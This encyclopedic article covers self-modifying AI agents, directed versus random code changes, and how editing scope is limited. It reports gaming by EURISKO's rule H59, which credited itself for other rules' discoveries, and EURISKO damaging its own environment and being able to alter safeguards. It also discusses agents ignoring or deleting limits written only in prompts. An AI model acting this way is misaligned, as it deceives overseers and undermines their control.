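# Self-modifying AI agents: directed changes to their own code and structure, compared with random ones

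## What it means for an agent to change itself

A self-modifying agent is a computer system that changes the code, structure or weights that determine how it works, then keeps running in the changed form. Most AI agents today have two parts, a large language model and a harness. The model is a neural network whose weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) normally stay the same between requests. The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop, so that it can work through a task over many steps instead of answering once. Self-modification was a mostly theoretical subject for decades, and it has become a practical one in large part because harnesses consist of files and language models are good at editing files.

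*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the harness, which is divided into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent also has a separate execution state, $X_t$, which includes the conversation so far, half-finished plans and short-term working memory. It normally discards $X_t$ when a task ends. Self-modification is a lasting change that the agent makes to the pair. A change in $X_t$ does not count, however strongly it affects what the agent does next.

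Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, turn this into a test with two conditions. First, the system must use feedback from its own runs to build or select a revision, and must keep the means of making further ones. Second, a later run must load the revision. An agent passes if it learns a reusable procedure or changes its rule for what to remember, even if people approve each change. It fails if it only adds lines to a log or shortens a long conversation by a fixed rule.

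The idea of a program that changes itself is about as old as the stored-program computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that keeps its program in the same memory as its data, so that it can in principle operate on its own program. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the planned ACE computer, Turing (1947) said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and proposed to achieve this by letting it "alter its own instructions". The first electronic stored-program computer ran at Manchester on 21 June 1948, according to the timeline *Alan Turing*. Early programmers let programs overwrite their own instructions, though mostly to save scarce memory. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO (1983) came closer to Turing's purpose. It held its own problem-solving rules as data that it could edit and test, but a person had to remove the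 unproductive ones. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, later defined self-programming as a division of labour in which the designers supply the principles for making new programs and the system settles the details at run time from its experience.

### Learning, retrying and building a successor

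Most machine learning is not self-modification, although it changes what a system does. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used feedback on its performance to play better, but its learning algorithm stayed as Samuel wrote it, so Ren and colleagues class it as a learning system rather than a self-improving one. Thórisson and colleagues also exclude ordinary learning, arguing that adjusting parameters inside a program does not compose a new program. This distinction is hard to apply to neural networks, because the parameters are most of the program, and definitions vary. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) reserves the term "self-modification" for agents that rewrite the prompts and code around frozen weights. Ren and colleagues also count weight updates as self-improvement if the training signal came from the agent's own runs.

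A workable rule distinguishes learning from self-modification by who or what determines the change. A network learns when engineers run a fixed training algorithm over it, while an agent modifies itself when it works out a change to its own weights and continues with the changed weights.

Retrying a task is not self-modification by itself. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error and tries another fix changes only its execution state, so it starts the next task with the same weights and the same harness. The agent does modify itself if it also saves what it learned to a file that it will load in later tasks.

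When a laboratory uses one model to help build the next, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this indirect improvement. In direct improvement, the system itself is responsible for all modifications. With indirect improvement, people decide what the new model contains, and the old one stays unchanged until they retire it. The distinction is not sharp, because Yampolskiy points out that after several thorough rewrites most of a system's original code may be gone, and one could then just as well describe it as building a different system with the same goals. The "self" that remains in such a case is continuity of operation, meaning that the old version made the change and the new version takes over its tasks, stored data and permissions.

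A program can also modify itself without improving. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code only to evade detection software. Yampolskiy places them on the lowest of three levels. Software on the middle level improves itself, and software on the top level gets better at improving itself. He illustrates the limits of the middle level with a program that optimizes source code for speed. Applied to its own source, it might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and soon nothing. In 2015 he knew of no working software on the top level. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, finds that some systems have since improved the way they produce their next updates, in limited settings, but finds no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

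### What an agent can change

The parts of an agent differ in depth, meaning how much of its later behaviour depends on them. Stored notes and instructions are the shallowest. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a component that reviews the record of a failed task, finds the cause (the paper's example is a wrong date format in a call to another program) and writes a short lesson into long-term memory. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the lesson and gives it to the model. Such a note works only as far as the model reads and follows it. In *MOSS*, which describes a system that rewrites the source code of agents in daily use, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the model follows any single note less reliably as notes pile up.

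Changes to an agent's tools, the programs it can call, go a little deeper. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that starts with only a command line and writes more tools while it solves a task. Writing a tool counts as self-modification only if the agent keeps the tool. In a demonstration reported by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote and kept a batch-lookup tool and a summarizing tool while working on spreadsheets from different regions of a simulated company. On the first task, the number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the work took 54.9 percent longer. Savings began with the second task and reached about 110,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, after five tasks. The demonstration illustrates how a tool can make up for the initial extra work on later tasks, but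 it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because it is a single public example and its two sets of cost figures do not quite agree.

Harness code determines, among other things, what the model sees and when the work stops. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) record one change from a system called Self-Harness, code that saves the current directory and restores it between shell commands, which would otherwise each start afresh. Cai and colleagues add that some faults exist only in the harness code. If the harness sends a message to the wrong place, rewording the instructions won't fix it.

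An agent can also change its weights, the layer below the harness. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters was given its own weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. It diagnosed a failure, edited the weights responsible without any training, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on unseen problems. The smaller models in one family either made no edit or broke themselves.

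Changing a neural network's architecture means changing which units it has and how they connect. NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, grows networks by adding units and connections and keeps the variants that perform well. An outside program makes those changes, so strictly speaking the networks do not modify themselves.

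The last part of the system is the improver, which proposes and writes changes. People usually write it, and it stays the same while the rest of the agent changes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exception, Hyperagents, in which a single program contains one agent that does the tasks and another that edits both agents, including its own editing procedure.

Thórisson and colleagues described a similar set of levels in 2012. A system can compose programs from fixed basic actions, add new basic actions, and change the principles that govern both. They warned that each further level makes the system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse. Without strong principles to guide it, a self-programming system is worse off than a conventional one because more can go wrong. They also noted that the levels must end with some program at the top that stays fixed.

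### The cycle of a change

A careful change follows the same steps whatever its depth. Someone, usually the designer, chooses which parts the agent may alter, called the scope. The improver then proposes an alteration to one version, the parent. This produces a candidate, a new version that the system has not yet adopted. Next the system either proves that the candidate is better or tests it by having an evaluator score it, preferably on held-out tasks, which played no part in proposing or selecting the change. An acceptance rule sets what the candidate must achieve before it replaces the parent or joins an archive, a store of earlier versions from which the improver can make new candidates. If the candidate passes, the system installs it and monitors its performance on real work. If it performs badly, a rollback returns the system to an earlier version known to work.

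Wei and colleagues compress the middle of this cycle into one line:

$$H_k = \text{Update}(H_{k-1}, \mathcal{B}_k)$$

$H_k$ is the harness after round $k$, and $\mathcal{B}_k$ is a batch of runs that the previous harness produced, with their outcomes and any feedback. The update covers diagnosis, proposal, assessment and admission. If no candidate change passes, the harness stays the same, so $H_k = H_{k-1}$. A candidate may alter the checks that the agent runs on its own work, but not the final evaluator, whose score decides whether the candidate is admitted.

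Shah and Kathrotia describe nearly the same loop in four stages (diagnose, propose, validate, deploy) and treat the scope as a design choice made beforehand. Neither loop has a separate stage for monitoring and rollback, perhaps because most research systems run on benchmarks, where a bad version does little harm.

### What a running system adds

Changing an agent in daily use can disrupt its work in progress. If its file-editing tool changes halfway through a long job, the second half may rest on different assumptions from the first. The new version must also be able to read all of the agent's stored state, such as conversations, memories, login details and settings. MOSS keeps this user data on a storage volume outside the software package that it replaces, so the data remains after an update. It tests candidates by running isolated trial copies that have no access to the volume.

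A change can disable the code needed to undo it. If the agent's own code carries out the rollback, a faulty patch that keeps that code from starting also prevents the rollback. MOSS therefore gives the job to a separate process on the host machine, which starts the new version, checks whether it is healthy and restores the last good version if the check fails. The separate process is also needed because a program that has shut itself down cannot start its replacement. A faulty change can also disable the improver, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that systems that rewrite it need strict isolation, or the search for improvements can break itself.

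Rollback also does not undo everything a bad version did. Wei and colleagues give the examples of a robot and a clinic. Restoring the robot's old software changes its future commands but does not reverse wear or injury, and restoring the clinic's does not bring back a missed treatment window. Notes and skills that the bad version wrote can also remain on the computer unless the recovery includes them.

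### Choosing a change and checking it

How a system chooses a change to itself is separate from how it checks the change before adopting it, though discussions of self-modification often confuse the two. A change is random if the system picks it without information about what it will do, and directed if the system picks it because evidence, or a model of the system, suggests that it will help. The system may adopt either kind without any check, or it may first require a mathematical proof of benefit, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine does. It may also predict the effect, for instance by replaying records of earlier runs in a simulator, or run a trial copy and measure the result, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with coding agents.

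| | Untested | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | Memory corruption: a fault overwrites part of a program, which runs on with the damage or crashes | Genetic programming: random variation produces many programs, and a scoring function selects among them |
| **Directed** | Unreviewed self-patch: an agent reads about a failure, writes a fix and uses it at once | Diagnosed and tested patch: an agent traces a recurring failure to its cause, and a trial copy shows whether the fix works |

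Memory corruption is hardly self-modification, since no part of the system makes the change on purpose, but it shows what happens when a change is neither guided by information nor tested. Genetic programming also starts with uninformed changes. As Thórisson and colleagues describe it, the first programs are generated at random, and later ones come from applying genetic operators to the best performers so far. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from testing the programs and keeping the best.

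An unreviewed self-patch has the opposite weakness. It is made for a reason, but the reason can be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia discuss agents that add a permanent rule to their instructions after a single failure. One failed run mixes real defects in the harness with accidents, such as a mistyped search pattern or a tool that timed out once, and the improver cannot tell them apart from that run alone. Some agents therefore wrote rules against violations that had never occurred. MOSS, which belongs in the last cell of the table, collects a batch of failures from real use, diagnoses them, and runs the patched agent on the requests that had failed.

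Real systems fall between purely random and fully directed change. Cai and colleagues describe earlier self-rewriting agents as making random mutations and keeping whatever scores well on a benchmark. But according to Shah and Kathrotia, the Darwin Gödel Machine inspects records of its coding runs before it edits itself, which makes its changes partly directed. How much direction a system needs depends in part on how many failures it can tolerate. Thousands of useless variants are acceptable in a laboratory population of small programs, but not in an agent with users waiting for it.

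## What random changes to a program do

A system that changes code at random chooses both where to edit and which edit to make by chance. It uses a few basic edits called mutation operators. Delete removes a statement or instruction, copy inserts a duplicate of one somewhere else, and swap exchanges two of them. Replace overwrites one with another, which may come from elsewhere in the program or from a list of permitted alternatives. Programmers also delete, copy and swap lines, but they have a reason for choosing each line. Random edits mostly reuse code that the program already contains, so the result tends to look like ordinary code with a piece missing or in an odd place.

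A single random edit may break a program, making it fail to compile, crash, run forever or give wrong answers. It may also leave the program's behavior unchanged on every test or, in rare cases, improve it. Edits leave behavior unchanged more often than software's reputation for brittleness suggests. For example, quicksort splits a list into two parts and then sorts each part. If a random edit swaps the two statements that sort the parts, the program sorts them in the opposite order and returns the same sorted list.

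### How many edits break a program

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how often programs still pass their tests after a random edit. They took 22 programs that passed all their tests, from short sorting routines to production software such as a web server and an image converter. For each program and each of three kinds of edit (delete, copy and swap), they made at least 200 variants with one random edit each and ran the tests. They did this for both C source code and assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. They edited only code that the tests execute, because an edit to code that never runs would pass automatically. They counted variants that compile to the same machine instructions as one variant.

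They define the mutational robustness of a program $P$, given a set of mutation operators $M$ and a test suite $T$, as the fraction of its one-edit variants that still compile and pass:

$$\text{MutRB}(P,T,M) = \frac{|\{P' = m(P) : m \in M,\ T(P') = \text{true}\}|}{|\{P' = m(P) : m \in M\}|}$$

A variant that passes the tests is called neutral. Across all programs and operators, 36.8 percent of variants were neutral, and the other 63 percent or so broke something the tests could detect. The lowest neutral share for any program was 21.2 percent.

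| Programs | Share of statements the tests execute | Average neutral | Lowest neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting routines | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| 4 small benchmark programs with thousands of tests each | 82–96% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| 14 production programs | about 38% on average | 43.7% | 22.1% |

Schulte and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of software and depends little on the quality of the tests. That holds for the lower end of the range, since more than a fifth of edits pass even where the tests execute every instruction. But the average is 17 percentage points higher for the production programs, whose tests are weaker, and some of the additional edits that pass probably introduce faults that no test caught. Results can also vary widely for a single program. The assembly code of an audio encoder scored 22.1 percent with one test suite and 72.3 percent with another.

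### What "neutral" means when the tests are incomplete

A neutral variant still passes the tests, but that doesn't show whether it computes exactly what the original did, does something different that is still correct, or is broken in a way the tests miss.

Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 neutral versions of bubble sort by hand and found that all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables with no effect on the output, and six did redundant work. Whether a variant counts as neutral depends heavily on the tests, however. When the tests checked only that the program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8 percent of variants passed, compared with roughly a quarter under tests that checked the sorting. More than half of all variants therefore ran without crashing but sorted incorrectly.

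Nobody can inspect a large program this way, and the risk there is in code that runs during testing but doesn't affect the results. For example, a permission check may run on every test request and refuse none, because all of them are legitimate. Deleting the check is then neutral in testing, but the program will no longer stop requests that the check would have refused.

Neutral edits can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues started with an insertion sort of fewer than 200 assembly instructions and applied random edits one after another, discarding every variant that failed. They produced 100 working versions, each 250 edits away from the original. These versions were more robust to further edits than the original, partly because they had gained useless instructions that an edit can damage without consequence. Robustness still increased slightly when the researchers prevented the programs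 from growing.

The result depends on discarding the failures at each step. If each random edit has a 36.8 percent chance of being harmless, independently of the others, the probability that ten edits made without testing in between will all be harmless is $0.368^{10}$, about 1 in 22,000.

### Accidental repairs

If a program already passes all its tests, a change can only improve it in ways the tests don't measure, such as by making it faster or fixing a bug they miss. To look for such fixes, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, wrote a test for each bug, and kept those tests hidden while they generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed a hidden test, which means it had fixed a planted bug. In total, the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs.

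Such repairs were rare. Of 55,000 neutral variants, 207 fixed a bug, or about 1 in 270, and two thirds of those came from two programs. Since only about a third of random source edits are neutral, roughly one edit in 800 produced a repair. Most repairs left the faulty line alone and changed other code so that the bug had no effect. The easiest bugs to fix were those that a single edit could undo, such as an extra statement that needed deleting. One bug that no variant fixed was a call to the wrong function, because the repair required the right function with exactly the right parameters to exist elsewhere in the program. Searching 20,000 variants instead of 5,000 didn't help.

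*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the central measurement in Java and also concluded that software is inherently robust. It found that neutral edits were concentrated in certain kinds of code, and that targeting those regions produced more neutral variants than untargeted changes did. Some knowledge of the code therefore helps even when the goal is only to avoid breaking it.

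### Edits that help only together

Random search becomes much harder when a repair needs more than one edit. Suppose a program has 1,000 sites that can be edited, with 20 possible replacements at each. That makes $1{,}000 \times 20 = 20{,}000$ possible single edits. If exactly one of them repairs a fault, a random edit has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success.

Now suppose the repair needs two specific edits at different sites, neither of which helps alone. The number of possible pairs is

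$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 999}{2} \times 20^2 \approx 200 \text{ million}$$

so a random pair succeeds about once in 200 million tries. If a test takes one second, 20,000 tests take five and a half hours and 200 million take more than six years. A repair that needs three edits would take some 42,000 years.

Partial credit greatly shortens the search. If only one of the two edits raises the score by itself, and the system keeps it, the search needs about 20,000 tries to find that edit and another 20,000 to find the second, for a total of 40,000 instead of 200 million. If either edit raises the score by itself, the search can start with whichever it finds first, and the average falls to 30,000.

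A neutral edit helps far less. Suppose both halves of the repair are neutral on their own and the system keeps every neutral variant, about 7,400 of the 20,000. A further random edit to one of these variants then completes the repair about once in 74 million tries. This is less than three times better than picking pairs of edits at random, because the system cannot tell the two useful variants from the thousands of others. The benefit of neutrality is that the program keeps working between the two edits. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* notes that neutral edits have combined usefully in practice, as Schulte's group later found several neutral mutations that together enabled a program to pass an additional test.

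An early experiment ran into this difficulty. In 1958 Friedberg proposed a machine that would learn to program itself by trying many programs and preferring, at each location, the instruction most often associated with success. According to The Harvard Crimson, which reported on the experiment before Friedberg published it, he simulated an imaginary computer named "Herman" on an IBM 704 and connected it to a "teacher" and a "learner". Friedberg described the machine's success as limited. On one of the simplest tasks he could think of, it failed several hundred thousand times before its first correct trial. At that rate, a task with two parts, each as hard as that one, would take several hundred thousand times longer if the machine got no credit for solving only one part.

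Scoring individual instructions was an attempt to give partial credit, but the value of an instruction depends on the instructions around it. An addition that is right in one program can be wrong in another, so an instruction's past successes are a noisy guide to its value. Still, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, compared runs with and without the scores and found that scoring could help the machine learn. They also studied how to partition a problem so that the machine could solve it in pieces.

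### Fisher's model: random steps in many dimensions

The calculation with pairs treats an edit as either right or wrong. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a model in which changes vary in size. It shows why random change gets less useful as a system gets more complex. The model represents each combination of $n$ traits as a point in a space with one axis per trait. One point is the best possible combination, and fitness falls with distance from it. The present version is at distance $z$ from this optimum, and a mutation moves it a distance $r$ in a random direction.

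Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the step and the straight line to the optimum. The squared distance after the step is $z^2 + r^2 - 2zrc$, which is smaller than $z^2$ only if $c > r/2z$. For a random direction in many dimensions, $c$ is approximately normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. The probability that the step helps is therefore

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

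where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

A step one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum has $r = 0.1z$. With $n = 100$ traits, the expression in brackets is $0.1 \times 10 / 2 = 0.5$, and the step helps with probability 0.31. With $n = 10{,}000$ traits, it is $0.1 \times 100 / 2 = 5$, and the probability drops to about 3 in 10 million. In 10,000 dimensions, almost every random direction lies within two degrees of a right angle to the line to the optimum, so nearly all of the step goes sideways.

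Shorter random steps help more often but achieve less. With $r = 0.001z$ and 10,000 traits, 48 percent of steps help, and a typical helpful one covers about a hundred-thousandth of the distance to the optimum. A step of $0.1z$ aimed straight at the optimum would cover a tenth of the distance in any number of dimensions. A step of that length helps if it points within 87 degrees of the right direction, so even weak evidence about the direction can help a great deal, provided that it is right more often than chance.

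Knowing where the fault is helps in a similar way. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version of the model in which each mutation affects only one module, and each module has its own set of traits. Suppose a system has 10,000 traits, but all its faults are in one module of 100 traits. If every edit changes only that module, a step of $0.1z$ again has a 0.31 chance of helping.

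Fisher's model rests on strong assumptions, so the numbers above don't predict how any real program would behave. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* names two of these assumptions, that there is a single optimum and that a mutation has the same effect in every version. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* adds that the traits are continuous and independent, and that one mutation can affect all of them. The formula also assumes that all directions are equally likely. Neural network weights are at least continuous, but program code breaks most of these assumptions. Many different programs can be correct, and the effect of an edit depends on the surrounding code. About a third of edits change nothing that tests can measure, while in Fisher's model a step almost always changes fitness. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* describes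 a variant somewhat closer to software, in which fitness stays high across a plateau and then drops steeply at the edge.

*Monotonicity of fitness landscapes and mutation rate control* applies the model to strings of symbols instead of continuous traits, and measures distance as the number of symbols that differ from a target. If one symbol in 1,000 is wrong and each has 20 alternatives, a random replacement corrects it once in 20,000 tries. If 500 are wrong, one replacement in 40 is an improvement. So the better a program gets, the less often a random change improves it. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* notes that in the original model, every mutation at the optimum is neutral or harmful. An agent that people already rely on is presumably much closer to the optimum than a randomly generated program is.

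### Languages that suit mutation

Whether a random edit succeeds also depends on the programming language. Two well-known systems owed much of their success to languages in which small changes to the text were likely to be meaningful.

Tierra, from the early 1990s, was a simulation in which short machine-code programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for memory and processor time. The programs descended from a hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions. Ray (1995), the ecologist who built Tierra, explains that 48 of these were no-operations, which do nothing when executed. Groups of four served as labels, so that a program could find its own beginning and end or jump to its copying routine. In ordinary machine code, a jump goes to a numbered address or a fixed distance away, so inserting one instruction can make many jumps land in the wrong place. A jump to a label still works after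 the code around it has moved. According to an EPFL summary, the instruction set was meant to make such changes and reorderings easier.

When memory filled up, a Tierra routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs and, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger, those that made the most errors. In runs that favoured small programs, self-copying programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight, a span of more than 1,500 generations. Some programs evolved into parasites of about 45 instructions, which had lost their own copying code and used a neighbour's. Programs shrank fastest when a mutation affected one individual in four per generation, and at higher rates the whole population sometimes died out.

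The other system is AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that searched for new mathematical concepts in the 1970s. AM represented each concept as a short definition in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering the definitions, such as by removing an argument or substituting one function for another. A surprising share of the results were meaningful. For example, a definition can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then applying the same test to the rest. If a mutation deletes the comparison, the remaining code tests whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

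Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was supposed to do the same with heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. At first it failed. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that the operators that had turned useful mathematical concepts into other useful concepts turned useful heuristics into rules that were almost always useless and often worse than useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute the difference to how the ideas were represented. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition of a mathematical idea tends to produce another mathematical idea. Lisp has no such connection with heuristics, which took long blocks of code to write, and a small change to that code seldom produced anything meaningful.

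Lenat's remedy was a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of small labelled slots, such as one for the conditions under which it might apply and one for the concepts it should create. The slots gave the program information about the format, purpose and usual running time of whatever it was about to change. Lenat writes that changes were now meaningful "almost all the time, rather than almost never", though this is his judgement rather than a count. Because the program had information about its own code as well as better code to mutate, the improvement is partly due to directed change.

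Another of EURISKO's tasks, a simulation of animal evolution, compared random and directed change more explicitly. Lenat found that evolution hardly progressed when mutation was random and progressed quickly when heuristics guided it. The heuristics recorded which changes had occurred together in successful animals, so an offspring might get thicker, whiter fur, a thicker layer of fat and smaller ears in one generation. Linking changes this way addresses the problem of pairs, because the system no longer has to find each part of a useful combination separately by chance. But the simulation was Lenat's own, and he cautioned that he did not know whether the idea held for real biology.

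Lenat also wrote that large programs are in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change will probably produce an error rather than a useful novelty. This is compatible with the robustness that Schulte and colleagues found three decades later, because about two thirds of random edits do produce an error and most of the rest produce nothing new.

### Where random search works best

Random changes work best in a laboratory search where tests take little effort and a failure wastes only the time it took to find it. Genetic programming builds programs this way. Genetic improvement applies the same idea to existing software. It makes small edits, runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, and keeps the new one if it still works and is better in some respect, such as speed, memory use or energy use. It can also trade one goal against another, such as a little accuracy for more speed.

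These methods have produced useful results on real software. Schulte and colleagues cite evolutionary repairs of C programs, including a systematic study of more than 100 bugs from open-source projects. They suspect that such searches succeed because so many edits are neutral, which lets a search change a program a great deal while keeping it working, but they say they have no definitive evidence for this. If a single edit is enough, one edit in 800 is a repair, and each test takes one second, finding a repair takes less than 15 minutes on average.

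A blind search also has one advantage over an expert, because it isn't limited by the expert's assumptions. Programmers who work independently on the same task tend to make the same mistakes. When Schulte and colleagues planted 15 bugs in a program and picked ten repairing variants at random, the ten together fixed an average of 1.7 different bugs, while perfectly correlated variants would have fixed only one. The random changes produced this modest diversity without any deliberate effort.

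EURISKO's most famous success shows how unfamiliarity with a field can help a program find unusual designs. Lenat had it design fleets for a war game with over a hundred pages of rules, and its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to keep fighting. A player thinking about real navies would have been unlikely to look for this. EURISKO's search was only partly random. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Lenat writes that mutations of the fleets were random at first, but that the program soon found patterns and turned them into heuristics. Because the battles were simulated, EURISKO could test as many bad designs as necessary at both stages.

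### The same edits in a running system

When a search over a population produces a broken variant, it deletes the variant and still has the parent. An agent that edits its only running copy lacks this protection, because each edit replaces the parent. At the rates in the planted-bug experiment, such an agent would pass through about 500 broken versions on average for every accidental repair, and it would need a way to recover from each one. It can't just keep editing until the program improves, because damage accumulates and the edit that would fix the program may depend on code that no longer runs.

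An untested edit to a running system may seem harmless only because nothing has gone wrong yet, and it may affect stored data or other programs before anyone notices. A laboratory can run thousands of tests on each variant before anyone depends on it. Random edits are no more likely to be useful in a running system than in the laboratory, so the agent risks much larger losses for the same rare gains. An improver that can partly predict what an edit will do, as a language model that has read the code may be able to, can avoid many of the worst edits, but it too has no protection from its mistakes if it edits the live program.

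EURISKO ran into these problems although heuristics guided many of its edits. Lenat wrote its control code so that the program could modify it, but he reports that these modifications always caused bugs. When EURISKO replaced one Lisp function in its code with a faster and stricter one, most of the replacements caused bugs and a few were improvements. It later learned to overwrite basic Lisp objects that its code relied on, and after that it was hard to stop it from destroying its environment. Under one experimental rule, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but by luck that rule was one of the first EURISKO selected for deletion.

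Another rule, H59, reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. He found that whenever some other rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, they could also have altered any safeguard he put there. He finally put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify.

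## Deciding which parts the agent may change

Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code only after the program had repeatedly damaged itself. Designers of later systems usually list in advance the files, settings and stored data that the improver may alter. The narrowest common scope covers instructions and tools. Wider ones add the rest of the harness, then the improver itself, and in a few systems the evaluator. Thórisson and colleagues warned that widening the scope makes a system more flexible but less stable.

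A limit on what the agent may change works only if something outside the agent enforces it. An instruction not to touch the test files is part of the prompt, so the model may ignore it and the improver may delete it. Read-only file permissions, or a separate process that the agent cannot write to, keep working however the agent's own code changes.

### Instructions and tools only

Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as changing mainly its own tools, which is a fairly narrow scope. A person can read a tool or a note and delete it without changing anything else.

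In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that changes to deeper parts of an agent are harder to trace or reverse. For example, if a new search tool gives wrong results, the log shows which tasks called it. It is harder to trace the failures caused by a new rule for shortening the conversation that removes something important, because every task has used the rule and a failure may appear many steps after the missing information was needed.

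The narrow scope leaves faults in the surrounding code unrepaired and doesn't guarantee that the lessons are right. Zhou and colleagues point out that a successful repair can still leave behind a memory that generalises too far, so the result of one task isn't enough to show whether the agent itself has improved.

### The whole harness

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent with a much wider scope, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits its entire Python codebase and uses the best version so far as the improver for the next round. Gödel Agent, which Ren and colleagues also cover, changes itself by monkey patching, or replacing functions in a program while it runs. In principle, such agents can repair any fault in their own code and find designs that nobody specified.

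An improver may use this freedom poorly. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, applied an unrestricted Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) to a new kind of task. HGM rewrites coding agents and favours those with successful descendants. They report that 72 percent of its variants only added another layer of code around a tool. Together, the variants solved 10 of 40 tasks in 640 runs, an average of 16 per task. The unmodified starting agent solved 8 with 16 attempts per task, so the rewriting added little beyond the effect of repeated attempts.

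A likely reason is that a wrapper is easy to add. It takes a few lines, seldom breaks existing code and looks like an improvement. An improver that may change anything must first find the cause of the failure, and most possible edits to a large codebase have nothing to do with it.

Fan and colleagues therefore tied edits to four regions of the agent with different functions:

- strategy, the instructions for planning and testing ideas
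- environment interface, the rules for running commands reliably
- perception, the code that cleans and filters command output before the model reads it
- domain knowledge, a library of guides that the agent loads when needed

After a failed run, a language model diagnoses what went wrong and assigns each weakness to a region. The improver then makes four calls, one per region. Each call has access to the edits already made and may leave its own region unchanged. The system checks each edit immediately. If an edit has a syntax error or prevents the agent from starting, the system restores that region and keeps the other edits instead of discarding the whole candidate.

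With this structure the system solved 15 of the 40 tasks, using at most 16 runs per task. It also diagnosed failures in detail and adapted a separate agent to each task, so the restricted scope doesn't account for all of the difference from HGM, which solved 10. The share of wrappers is more direct evidence about the quality of the proposals, though it comes from one model and one set of tasks. Limiting changes to the four regions also means the system couldn't fix a fault in the loop that connects them.

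### An editable improver

A fixed improver is similarly limited, because it can only search for changes in the way its designers planned. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the outer loop of selection and testing is fixed, and so is the procedure for studying past results and writing an instruction for the next change. This limitation matters less in coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself, than in a field like poetry, where learning to write better poems doesn't make the agent a better programmer.

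Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this limit by making the improver part of the program it edits. In each round, the system selects a parent from an archive, favouring programs with high scores and few working children. The parent's improver receives its own code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left. Its first instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. The child inherits any changes to the improver and uses them if it later becomes a parent. A forerunner, the Self-Taught Optimizer (Eric Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), began with a short program that asked a language model to improve other programs, and then ran that program on its own code.

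Zhang and colleagues tested whether an editable improver helps by comparing it with the original improver, held fixed for the whole run. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised writing rewards to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, and were tested on writing one to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

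| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver, with archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Editable improver, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Editable improver, with archive | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

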